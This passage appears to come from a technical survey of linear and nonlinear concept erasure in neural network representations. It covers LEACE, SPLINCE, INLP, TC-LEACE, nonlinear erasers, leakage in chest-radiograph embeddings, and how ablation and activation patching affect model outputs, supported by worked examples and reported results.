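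*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which adds a second condition. If t is the covariance between the activation and the task label, the edit must satisfy Et = t as well as Ec = 0. SPLINCE is the linear edit that meets both conditions with the smallest average squared change to the activation. Both conditions can hold only if c and t are not parallel. In the example, t = (0.5, 1), and the only linear map that sends (0, 1) to zero and preserves t turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, 2x₁).

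The extra condition doesn't preserve any more linear information. LEACE's output (x₁, x₁) and SPLINCE's output (x₁, 2x₁) both contain only x₁, so a refitted predictor explains 25% of the variance of y in either case. Holsteg and colleagues prove more generally that refitting a linear classifier without regularisation gives identical predictions after any two projections that delete the same subspace. The choice of projection can matter if the classifier is frozen, as the later layers of a language model usually are, or if regularisation penalises large weights.

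Holsteg and colleagues tested the frozen case by editing the last layer of three Llama language models. They measured how strongly a profession's stereotypes and its factual gender (as in "waitress") affected the odds that the model would continue with "he" rather than "she". In Llama 2 7B, before the edit, one unit on the stereotype scale multiplied these odds by 3.59, and one unit on the factual scale multiplied them by 15.71. All three erasers they tested reduced the stereotype factor to between 0.79 and 0.85. The factual factor fell to 5.90 with SAL and 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE, which therefore protected the factual signal from erasure without keeping its effect constant.

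Preserving the covariance does not guarantee a better prediction either. In the four-point example, the best predictor of y before erasure is x₂/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. With this predictor frozen, the error is 0.75 after LEACE but 1 after SPLINCE, which is no better than always predicting zero. Holsteg and colleagues say they have no theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

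### The spectrum after LEACE

LEACE is generally an oblique projection, and oblique projections can push singular values above their interlacing limits. The covariance matrix of the edited activations nevertheless interlaces with Σ. Let Π be the orthogonal projection onto the removed directions in whitened coordinates. Whitened activations have covariance I, so after the projection they have covariance I − Π, and after unwhitening

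Σ′ = Σ^{1/2}(I − Π)Σ^{1/2} = Σ − Σ^{1/2}ΠΣ^{1/2}.

If Π has rank k, LEACE subtracts a matrix of rank k with no negative eigenvalues. To obtain the usual windows, let B = (I − Π)Σ^{1/2}. Then Σ′ = BᵀB, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as BBᵀ = (I − Π)Σ(I − Π). This is an orthogonal compression of Σ, so the interlacing theorem gives

λᵢ₊ₖ(Σ) ≤ λᵢ(Σ′) ≤ λᵢ(Σ).

In the four-point example, Σ has eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38. LEACE leaves 2 and 0, and mean projection leaves 1 and 0. SPLINCE leaves 5 and 0, which exceeds the upper limit.

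The total variance that LEACE removes equals its mean squared change, which is 1 in the example. This equality also holds for orthogonal projections when the mean is zero. Since LEACE makes the smallest change, it leaves at least as much variance as an orthogonal projection that erases the same concept.

The edit can still make individual activations longer. In the example, it maps (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is 41% longer. Interlacing can also fail on data whose covariance differs from that of the data used to fit the edit. For instance, the same map doubles the total variance of activations that vary only in x₁.

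*LEACE* reports that when its method erased a concept at every layer, activations grew without limit at certain layers of some models, but that this never happened with SAL. An exact LEACE edit can't increase the total variance of the data it was fitted on, so the growth must have come from something else, such as atypical activations or numerical error. The paper's remedy was to mix the LEACE map with the orthogonal one whenever the calculated total variance rose. The mixture still guards the concept, because both maps send c to zero.

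### When the estimated direction is wrong

In practice, a researcher estimates c from a sample. If the estimate differs from the true direction by an angle θ, projecting out the estimate leaves a component of c with length ‖c‖ sin θ. A 10-degree error leaves about 17% of the concept's amplitude, or 3% of its squared amplitude.

How much a probe can recover depends on the size of the remaining difference between the class means relative to the noise. Suppose two equally common classes have means 6 standard deviations apart, with equal normally distributed noise in every direction. The best linear classifier is then right 99.9% of the time. If an edit projects out a direction 10 degrees away from the difference between the means, the means remain 1.04 standard deviations apart, and the best linear classifier is still right 70% of the time.

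Estimating a direction this accurately can require many labelled activations. With n activations split evenly between the classes, the error in the mean difference has a typical length of 2√(d/n) standard deviations, where d is the number of dimensions. If the true difference is D standard deviations, then tan θ is about 2√(d/n)/D. For d = 4,096, reducing θ to 10 degrees takes about 15,000 activations when D = 6 and about 527,000 when D = 1.

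Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, measured this effect on artificial data with 1,024 dimensions, where the label depended only on the sign of the first coordinate. They estimated the direction on one sample, trained a new probe on a second, and tested it on a third. The probe's AUROC after erasure was 0.881 when they estimated the direction from 100 examples, 0.572 when they used 8,000, and 0.499 when they removed the true direction instead. The estimated direction was off by about 76 degrees with 100 examples and 24 degrees with 8,000, according to the formula above. A probe's success after erasure therefore doesn't prove that the concept has a second direction.

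Some methods remove eigenvectors of an estimated matrix rather than a mean difference. The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds the error in such a direction. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient version. Let Σ̂ be the estimate of Σ, and let θ be the angle between their j-th eigenvectors. Then

sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖/δ,

where ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ here means the largest singular value of the difference, and δ is the gap between the j-th eigenvalue of Σ and its nearest neighbour. The original theorem uses gaps between eigenvalues of Σ and eigenvalues of Σ̂. Yu and colleagues need only those of Σ.

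If the eigenvalues are 6 and 1 and the estimation error is 0.4, sin θ is at most 0.16, so the estimated direction is off by at most about 9 degrees. If they are 6 and 5.5, the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. Small errors can indeed cause large rotations when eigenvalues are nearly equal. Changing diag(1.01, 1) to diag(1, 1.01) moves each entry by at most 0.01 but turns the top eigenvector by 90 degrees. The sorted eigenvalues don't change, so an accurately estimated spectrum doesn't imply accurately estimated directions.

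Yu and colleagues prove a similar bound for singular vectors, using gaps between squared singular values. This bound suits methods such as SAL, which find their directions from the matrix of covariances between activations and several classes.

### Erasure steps do not count dimensions

INLP stops when a new classifier can no longer predict the concept, and researchers have treated the number of steps as the number of dimensions a network uses for the concept. Jin and colleagues proved in August 2026 that applying an invertible linear map to the representation can change the number of steps, even though such a map preserves all the information in the representation.

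In the four-point example, INLP needs two steps to erase the label from (x₁, x₂). If we replace the second coordinate with x₂ − x₁, the coordinates become x₁ and the label itself, which are uncorrelated, so INLP removes the label's coordinate and stops after one step. We can recover either version from the other, so the number of steps isn't determined by the information they share.

Jin and colleagues prove the result for activations (s + an, n), where s and n are independent and normally distributed and the label is the sign of s. INLP with least squares takes one step if a = 0 and two for any other a, however small. In both cases, removing a single suitable direction obliquely makes the activation independent of the label. The information about the label that remains after INLP's first step grows gradually as a moves away from 0. A linear predictor can then explain 12.7% of the label's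 variance when a = 1 but only 0.6% when a = 0.1, so a practical stopping rule could easily miss the second direction at a = 0.1.

In higher-dimensional spaces, INLP can remove many more directions than the concept requires. For a concept that required two directions in an eight-dimensional space, INLP removed two in the original coordinates but all eight after each of 200 random maps that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others.

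Jin and colleagues also tested activations from V-JEPA2, a video model, using hand contact with an object as the concept. Before erasure, a probe's AUROC was 0.822 both in the original coordinates and after invertible maps. After ten erasure steps, it was 0.665 in the original coordinates but averaged 0.776 when they erased in the transformed coordinates. AUROC was higher in the transformed coordinates in all 25 comparisons, even though they trained a new probe each time.

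The count depends on the coordinates because INLP uses ordinary perpendicularity, which invertible maps generally don't preserve. Rotations do preserve it, and they didn't change the results on V-JEPA2. Jin and colleagues prove that the count stays the same under invertible maps if one measures angles using the covariance matrix and the classifier's regularisation changes with the coordinates. But they caution that there is no special reason to think this geometry reflects a concept's meaning.

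The number of directions that LEACE removes doesn't depend on the coordinates, because an invertible linear map preserves the rank of the covariance between the representation and the label. But for a binary label that rank is at most one, so it can't measure how many dimensions a network uses for the concept.

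## Information that survives linear erasure

Linear guardedness, the property that LEACE achieves, requires only that every class of a concept has the same average activation. The classes can still differ in how widely their activations spread. They can also differ within subgroups, in ways that cancel out over the whole population. A later classifier's outputs can together reveal the class even when no single linear score does.

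### Equal means, different spread

Suppose an activation is a single number x, normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes but with standard deviation 1 in one class and 3 in the other. Because the means are equal, x linearly guards the class, but values far from zero come mostly from the wider class. If the classes are equally common, the most accurate rule predicts the wider class when |x| is above about 1.57, where the two bell curves cross. About 88% of the narrower class falls below this cut-off and 60% of the wider class falls above it, so the rule is right 74% of the time.

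The effect grows with the number of dimensions. With ten independent coordinates like this one, a cut-off on the squared length of the activation is right 99% of the time.

### Balanced overall, readable within each task class

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the surgeons are men. Each activation has one coordinate for profession (0 for nurses, 1 for surgeons) and one for gender (0 for women, 1 for men). The table shows what LEACE and a variant called TC-LEACE do when they erase gender.

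| Group | Share | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |
| Male nurses | 10% | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |
| Female surgeons | 10% | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| Male surgeons | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |

LEACE makes the second coordinate constant. It also has to change the first, which originally contained only the profession and averaged 0.2 for women and 0.8 for men. After the edit, the first coordinate averages 0.5 for both, but within each profession women score 0.6 higher than men. Anyone who knows a person's profession can therefore tell their gender by checking whether this coordinate is above 0 for a nurse or above 1 for a surgeon.

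He and colleagues prove that no eraser can avoid this conflict when the task and the concept are both binary and statistically associated. The covariance between the activation and gender is the sum of two parts, one from within the professions and one from the difference between the professions' means. Guarding gender overall makes this sum zero. If the professions still have different means, the first part must therefore cancel the second, so gender remains linearly readable within at least one profession.

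Their variant, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), removes the differences between means within each task class instead of the overall difference. In the example, it leaves activations that depend only on profession. One can still guess gender from profession with 80% accuracy, but the activations give no further information about gender.

### Chest tubes and faces

In November 2026, He and colleagues measured this kind of leakage in 19,237 chest radiographs from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one. RAD-DINO, a network trained on radiographs, turned each image into an embedding of 768 numbers. They fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained attackers on the erased embeddings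 of a second group, and tested the attackers on a third. Each attacker was either a logistic regression or a small nonlinear network, whichever did better on validation data.

| AUROC for | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
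| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers could still predict tubes from the LEACE embeddings with an AUROC of 0.771. Two common checks would have missed this. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the algebra requires. The embedding alone also predicted tubes less well (0.804) than the diagnosis alone (0.886), which could be mistaken for evidence that the embedding reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis.

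Part of the linear attacker's success came from estimation error, because the erasers were fitted on other patients. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the released embeddings themselves, a linear attacker still reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 for TC-LEACE. Neither eraser stopped nonlinear attackers.

LEACE also made pneumothorax much harder for a linear classifier to detect. In the nurse and surgeon example, LEACE narrows the gap between the two largest groups, female nurses and male surgeons, from 1 to 0.4. Here, the corresponding groups are patients with neither a tube nor pneumothorax and patients with both. Comparisons between an image with a tube and one without accounted for 73% of the linear classifier's drop in performance. TC-LEACE avoided most of this drop while leaving about as much leakage within each diagnosis as LEACE.

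A different edit, which subtracts from each embedding the overall average difference associated with having a tube, made the leakage worse. It raised the nonlinear attacker's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited embeddings, depending on the image network.

The medical results come from a single pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. He et al. therefore also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image networks. After LEACE, linear attackers scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces, but nonlinear ones scored 0.86 to 0.90. Within task classes, attackers kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over chance. TC-LEACE preserved more task accuracy than LEACE mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant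 after correction for multiple tests.

### Several outputs taken together

People often erase a concept from a representation and then train a classifier on the result, hoping that its predictions will not depend on the concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) examines whether this works for log-linear classifiers, which convert an affine score for each label into probabilities. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a classifier with two labels cannot leak a concept that is guarded against log-linear models. With more than two labels, the predictions can reveal the concept completely.

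The example with standard deviations 1 and 3 shows how extra labels can reveal information about the class. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the labels "negative", "neutral" and "positive" the scores −x, 1.57 and x, and outputs the label with the highest score. Each score has the same average in both classes. But the output is "neutral" exactly when |x| is below 1.57, so someone who sees only this label can guess the class correctly 74% of the time. Without the neutral label, the output would depend only on the sign of x, which carries no information about the class. If x were instead always 0 in one class and either 3 or −3 in the other, the output of the three-label classifier would reveal the class every time.

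Checking each score separately would miss this leak, so an audit has to test whether a probe can predict the concept from all the outputs together.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe can fail after an edit even though the information is still easy to read. Suppose activations store a label twice, as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a probe reads only the first coordinate. If we project out that coordinate, the frozen probe always receives zero, so it gives the same output for every input, but a refitted probe can read the label from the second coordinate without error.

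In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 7,500 mathematics problems in each of eleven languages. The differences between these averages gave a ten-dimensional language subspace at each layer. They then projected this subspace out of the activations for 250 other problems and used linear probes to identify the language. The table shows the probes' accuracy at one intermediate layer of each model. All the probes were 100% accurate before the projection, and guessing gives about 9%.

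| Model | Frozen, language subspace removed | Frozen, high-variance directions removed | Refitted, either removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 36% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | 24% | 19% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1 | 34% | 29% | 100% |
| R1-Distill | 95% | 99% | 100% |

The third column shows the results of a control that removes the ten directions in which the activations vary most, chosen without language labels. This control lowered the frozen probes' accuracy about as much as removing the language subspace did, so the probes' failure does not show that the subspace is specific to language. Removing ten random directions had no effect. Refitted probes were at least 99.7% accurate at every layer, rank and strength that Punglia and colleagues tested.

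This does not contradict the theorem on linear guardedness, because the projection did not guard language in the data given to the probes. Removing the differences between eleven averages makes them equal only on the problems used to calculate them. On the second set of problems, the subspace contained as little as 24% to 45% of the squared difference between two translations of the same problem, depending on the model. The researchers also tried a subspace made of the main directions in which translations of a problem differ, but this subspace isn't designed to make the averages equal on any data.

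Refitted probes can also fail when the information is still there. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested MiMiC, an edit that matches the means and covariances of toxic and non-toxic activations. Nonlinear probes predicted toxicity with 86.8% accuracy before the edit, but only 71.3% when refitted after it. MiMiC is an invertible map, so it cannot destroy information, and new probes trained after undoing the map reached 84.9%. Probing after an edit can therefore prove that information is present but not that it is absent, because a failure may be due to the kind of probe or the amount of training data.

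### Erasing more than the means

To stop any predictor from recovering the class, an eraser has to give all classes the same distribution of activations, not just the same mean. Many nonlinear methods measure the remaining difference between these distributions with a kernel, which compares two activations by taking the dot product of a possibly infinite list of features computed from each. With a Gaussian kernel, two distributions have the same average features only if they are identical.

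*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that fixes the number of dimensions to keep and uses gradient descent to find an orthogonal projection that makes the distance between the classes' average features small. A stronger version first projects out the differences between the class means. Interlacing still applies, but the windows are very wide because LEOPARD may keep only 150 of the 768 dimensions of a BERT embedding.

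*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes Obliviator, a method that trains a nonlinear encoder instead. The method measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the sum of the squared singular values of the covariance between features of the activation and features of the concept. If the features were the original coordinates and class labels, HSIC would be zero exactly when the activation linearly guards the concept. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only when the activation and the concept are independent.

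Obliviator trains an encoder to reduce the statistical dependence, measured by HSIC, between the encoded activations and the concept, while keeping their dependence on the original activations and, if available, the task labels high. It then looks for functions of the encoded activations that vary with the information to be kept but have zero covariance with functions of the concept. It repeats both steps on the result.

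Akbari and colleagues explain that computing kernel features once and erasing the concept from them linearly protects only against readers that are linear in those features. A reader that applies a further nonlinear function may still recover the concept. Similarly, making two groups' averages of x and x² equal removes any difference in variance, but their averages of x⁴ may still differ.

The conditional autoencoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) also minimises HSIC with the concept, but it preserves other information by requiring a decoder to reconstruct the original activation from the encoded one and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label, the encoded activation needs to contain only the information that the label doesn't provide.

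The paper proves a theorem for an ideal case in which the concept and the rest of the activation's content are independent and together determine the activation. If the encoded activation is independent of the concept and the decoder reconstructs perfectly, no other encoding that is independent of the concept retains more information about the original. The theorem assumes the encoding's independence from the concept, which is the hard part of erasure. The paper does not prove that training achieves this independence or perfect reconstruction.

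### What nonlinear erasure costs

The table shows results for erasing gender from BERT embeddings of biographies. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time. The LEOPARD rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the Obliviator and autoencoder rows come from the October 2026 paper. The two papers used different nonlinear probes, so small differences between their results mean little.

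| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

LEOPARD uses only linear maps, which is a disadvantage when a network encodes a concept nonlinearly. On tweets labelled by dialect, it had to cut the embedding to 15 dimensions to lower the accuracy of dialect probes from 88.0% to 57.2%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier nonlinear methods lowered dialect accuracy further, to 53.7%, and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%.

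*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also tested its own autoencoder with other kinds of probe. On a second dialect dataset, where guessing is right 50.1% of the time, a four-layer neural network reached only 52.9% accuracy. But a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the most similar examples, reached 57.3%, so testing only the neural network would have overstated how complete the erasure was.

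The paper then tested independence directly by comparing HSIC on new data with its value after shuffling the concept labels. On this dataset, none of 20 samples of 1,000 edited activations showed a significant dependence on dialect, but 13 of 20 samples of 5,000 did. Without the edit, all 20 samples of each size showed it. The edit therefore greatly weakened the dependence, but the theorem's independence condition did not hold.

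*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) edits activations in small steps. Each step uses the gradient of a nonlinear probe for the concept to find a change that would affect the probe's prediction. It keeps only the part of this change that lies along directions in which similar unedited activations vary, which is meant to protect other information. This is repeated many times, and the probe is retrained every eight rounds. The best version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the classes' spreads differ most, which directly addresses the kind of leak in the example with standard deviations 1 and 3.

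Avitan and colleagues compared methods on 39 combinations of a language model and a concept, allowing each method to lower accuracy on a control task by at most 3 percentage points. Nonlinear probes refitted after erasure beat the majority guess by an average of 18.6 points for LEACE, 4.0 for Obliviator and 0.0 for MANCE++. MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 cases and brought the probe to chance in 32 of them, while Obliviator brought it to chance in 13. Without its restriction to natural directions, MANCE++ left an average of 9.8 points. Avitan and colleagues caution that the results come from one kind of probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. The probe that measures leakage and the one that guides the edits are both small neural networks.

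The conflict in the nurse and surgeon example would remain even with a perfect nonlinear eraser. As He and colleagues prove, if a binary task and a binary concept are associated, an activation that is independent of the concept but still informative about the task must contain information about the concept once the task label is known. This can happen even without an association. Suppose the task label and the concept are independent coin flips, and the activation is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The activation alone contains no information about the concept, but together with the task label it determines the concept.

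Separating a concept from the task before erasing the concept can reduce the loss of task accuracy. When Pont and Garth added this step before existing erasers, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose by an average of 21.89 points, with similar levels of leakage.

### Readable information and information the network uses

Information that survives linear erasure is a risk if someone else can train a classifier to recover it. A hospital that shares embeddings cannot control which classifiers the recipients train or which labels they already have, so its tests should include attackers who use nonlinear classifiers and know the diagnosis. One successful attack is enough to show a problem.

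A successful probe shows only that the information is available, not that the network uses it. The later layers are not retrained after an edit, so in that respect they are more like a frozen probe than a refitted one. But they are also nonlinear, so they can use information that a linear probe misses. For example, if two ReLU neurons take x and −x as inputs, their outputs sum to |x|, which is enough for a later layer to tell the narrow class from the wide one. A probe on the edited activation cannot show whether a trained network contains such neurons.

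An edit can also change behaviour without destroying any information. In Qwen2.5, Punglia and colleagues weakened the language component in layers 10 to 19 and strengthened it in layers 20 to 27. Each edit only rescales the component, so one could undo it exactly. The setting that gave the highest mathematics accuracy raised it from 62.8% to 65.8%, but lowered the share of answers in the question's language from 99.8% to 80.6%.

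## From a projection at one layer to a change in output

Projecting a subspace out of an activation h subtracts Qh, the component of h in that subspace. How much this changes the output depends on every later layer. At the last layer, only a normalisation step and one matrix remain, so we can calculate the change exactly. At earlier layers, exact results need special inputs or strong assumptions. Without those, we have only worst-case bounds, which are often enormous, and estimates that hold for small edits.

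### At the last layer

A language model usually normalises its final activation h, then scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the result with that token's vector w. RMS normalisation, a common form, multiplies h by √d/‖h‖, where d is the number of entries in h. We ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero and absorb any learned gains into the token vectors. Let κ = u·h/‖h‖ be the cosine of the angle between h and the removed direction u.

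1. The removed part has length |κ|‖h‖, so by Pythagoras the kept part Ph has length √(1 − κ²)‖h‖.
2. Before the edit, normalisation multiplies Ph, along with the rest of h, by √d/‖h‖.
3. After the edit, it multiplies Ph by √d/(√(1 − κ²)‖h‖).

The edit therefore enlarges every component it keeps by a factor of (1 − κ²)^{−1/2}. This factor is 1.005 for κ = 0.1, 1.25 for κ = 0.6 and 2.29 for κ = 0.9. For a subspace of several dimensions, κ² is the fraction of h's squared length that lies in the subspace.

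For example, let h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), so that κ = 0.6. Normalisation (omitting the constant √d) gives (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and (0, 1) after it. The score of a token with the vector (0, 5) rises from 4 to 5, even though its vector is perpendicular to u. The score of a token with the vector (5, 2) falls from 4.6 to 2, so the highest-scoring token changes.

If every token vector were perpendicular to u, deleting u would leave the ranking of tokens unchanged but increase the differences between their scores by 25%. A lead of 2, or odds of 7.4 to 1, would become a lead of 2.5, or 12.2 to 1. Deleting a direction can therefore make a model more confident even when no token vector has a component along it. Projecting u out of the token vectors instead avoids this because it leaves the normalisation unchanged.

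### Inputs that a weight edit leaves alone

At earlier layers, we can guarantee that an edited matrix gives exactly its original output on chosen inputs. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that generate images from a text prompt. Attention layers in these models multiply the embeddings of the prompt's words by weight matrices. For such a matrix W, the method takes the embeddings of the concepts to preserve as the columns of a matrix C, and adds a change ΔW that satisfies ΔW C = 0. The edited matrix then gives the original output for every linear combination of the columns of C.

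Let t be the embedding of the concept to erase, let t⊥ be its component perpendicular to all the preserved embeddings, and let t* be a harmless replacement. The edit is

ΔW = W(t* − t) t⊥ᵀ / ‖t⊥‖².

A preserved embedding has dot product zero with t⊥, so its output doesn't change. The dot product of t with t⊥ is ‖t⊥‖², so the output for t becomes Wt*. If t* is the orthogonal projection of t onto the preserved subspace, then t* − t = −t⊥, and the edited matrix is an ordinary input-side projection, W(I − uuᵀ) with u = t⊥/‖t⊥‖. No such edit exists if t is a combination of preserved embeddings, because then t⊥ = 0.

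An earlier method, Unified Concept Editing, penalises changes to preserved concepts but doesn't prevent them. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a preserved concept overlaps with the target, the method must change that concept by at least a fixed proportion of the change to the target. They measure the overlap after rescaling the space to account for all the embeddings involved.

The edit exactly preserves the matrix's output on the listed embeddings and their linear combinations. In a full prompt, each word's embedding depends on context and may lie outside this subspace. The edit can change the outputs for those words, and later layers mix the changed outputs with the preserved ones. Edits to several layers can also interfere with one another, as Kim and colleagues found with their backdoor edit, because each changes the inputs to later layers.

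Some methods instead protect a component of every activation. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds a sensitive direction in an image model's activations and subtracts only the part of it that is perpendicular to a protected subspace. This leaves the activation's component in the protected subspace unchanged, but the next layer's output also depends on the component that changed. For example, if the protected coordinate x₁ is 1 and the edit changes x₂ from −2 to 0, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) goes from 0 to 1.

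The effect on images therefore has to be measured, and a standard way is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is zero if those statistics match. Shi and colleagues report an FID of 1.15 between ordinary images from the original and edited models, compared with 16.64 for the next-best method. Their edit also reduced nudity detections on a set of risky prompts from 646 to 5.

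*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) describes a projection that leaves every vector in a kept subspace unchanged, but its main experiments use a softer version without this guarantee. Erasing the cartoon character Snoopy changed images of Mickey Mouse by an FID of 4.43 and images of dogs by 1.95. A similar method that does not protect other concepts changed them by 5.72 and 2.32.

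### When contributions simply add up

Khemais derives exact results for any input from three assumptions: each component of the network adds its own term to the residual stream, the network's decision between two answers depends on the sign of a linear score s, and deleting some terms leaves the others unchanged. Each component therefore contributes a number to the score. The removed mass q is the sum of the deleted contributions, so the score after the ablation is s − q.

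The small transformers that Khemais trained have no final normalisation, so their scores are linear. Each input is a list of keys and values, followed by a marker and a displayed token, and the network must output the value for the correct key. Under marker A the displayed token is the key itself, but under marker B it is a scrambled version that the network must first unscramble. A positive score means the network uses the displayed token as the key, and a negative score means it unscrambles the token first.

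Suppose the score is 5 for an input with marker A and −3 for a matching input with marker B. If an ablation removes 4 from the first score and −4 from the second, both become 1. The network now takes both tokens literally, so it still answers A correctly but gets B wrong. Khemais proves that both scores land on their original average, s̄, exactly when two conditions hold:

- The removed masses for the two inputs add up to zero.
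- Their difference equals the difference between the original scores, so nothing that remains distinguishes the inputs.

A trained network never meets these conditions exactly. In general, the scores after the ablation are

s̄ − q̄ + Ψ/2 for A and s̄ − q̄ − Ψ/2 for B,

where q̄ is the average removed mass and Ψ is the difference that remains between the scores. Both decisions therefore follow the sign of s̄ whenever |s̄| > |q̄| + |Ψ|/2. If the ablation in the example removed 4.2 and −3.6 instead, then q̄ = 0.3 and Ψ = 0.2. The scores would be 0.8 and 0.6, so the network would still take both tokens literally.

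Khemais checked this inequality for 39 ablations of five networks, using 120 pairs of inputs for each. It held for only 10.0% of pairs, although both decisions followed the sign of s̄ for 44.5%. The inequality is hard to satisfy because s̄ tends to be small, as the average of a positive and a negative score. The median size of s̄ was 8% of the original difference between the scores, compared with 14% for q̄ and 21% for Ψ.

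Ablating a single attention head in one network made it wrongly unscramble 93% of the tokens under marker A, while it still answered 96.3% of inputs correctly under marker B. Ablating the MLP in the same layer as well reversed the failure, so that the network took 97.7% of the tokens under marker B literally and answered 99.7% of inputs correctly under marker A. This reversal can't happen if both ablations meet the two conditions. For the combined ablation, q̄ was 6.3 in size and s̄ only 4.2, so the removed masses were far from cancelling.

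### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Under the same three assumptions, patching component i from input A into input B changes B's score by cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B), where cᵢ is the component's contribution. Ablating the component changes B's score by −cᵢ(B). Neither change bounds the other, because only the patching change depends on cᵢ(A).

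Khemais constructs a case where patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one component does not. Three components each contribute 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and the rest of the network adds 0.5 on both, so the score is 3.5 for A and −1 for B.

| Edit on input B | Change in score | New score | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one component from A | +1.5 | 0.5 | yes |
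| Ablate one component | +0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| Ablate all three components | +1.5 | 0.5 | yes |

Because the components are redundant, patching any one of them is enough to change the answer, but ablating any one of them is not. A researcher who used only one of these methods would get a correct but incomplete result. In real models, later components can compensate for an ablation, but a weak ablation effect doesn't prove that they did, since the effect is weak here without any compensation.

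The same disagreement appeared in a trained network. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP flipped the answer for 85% of pairs. With the weights that produce that output ablated, the network still answered 57% of the receiving inputs correctly.

### When one component reads another

In an ordinary transformer layer, deleting one term does change others, because the MLP reads the stream after the attention heads have written to it. Let r be the stream at that point, and let g(r) be what the MLP adds, with its normalisation included. Ablating a head subtracts some vector η from r, so the MLP now adds g(r − η). The additive model misses the change

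Δ = g(r − η) − g(r).

If one also projects the MLP's output, the missing term is PΔ. If one edits only the MLP, η is zero and so is Δ. When the layer feeds directly into a linear score, the additive model's entire error is the missing term's effect on that score.

For a small η, Δ is approximately −Jη, where J is the Jacobian of g at r, the matrix that gives the MLP's response to tiny changes in its input. Khemais proves that the error of this approximation is at most Λ‖η‖², where Λ limits how quickly J changes. In one dimension, for example, let g(r) = r², r = 3 and η = 0.5. The exact change is 2.5² − 3² = −2.75 and the approximation is −6 × 0.5 = −3, so the error is 0.25. Halving η would halve the approximate change but quarter the error.

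To see whether the interaction matters in practice, Khemais measured the gap between the additive model's score and the edited network's actual score. Across the 39 ablations, the additive model tended to predict fewer answers correctly when the gap was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). On a second task with a different network, the correlation was −0.90 over 15 ablations. In the first 14 ablations, a threshold clearly separated good predictions from bad ones, but nine of the full 39 didn't fit it. The size of the interaction can therefore rank ablations by how well the additive model describes them, but it doesn't give a reliable cut-off.

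Ablations in different layers also interact. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) splits the additive model's error into terms from within each edited layer and a cross-layer remainder. For two layers, the remainder is the change in score from editing both, minus the changes from editing each alone. Across 18 multi-layer ablations, the median size was 0.59 for the remainder, 0.31 for the combined within-layer terms, and 0.30 for the total error. The parts often cancelled, so a bound on the within-layer terms alone would give little information about the total.

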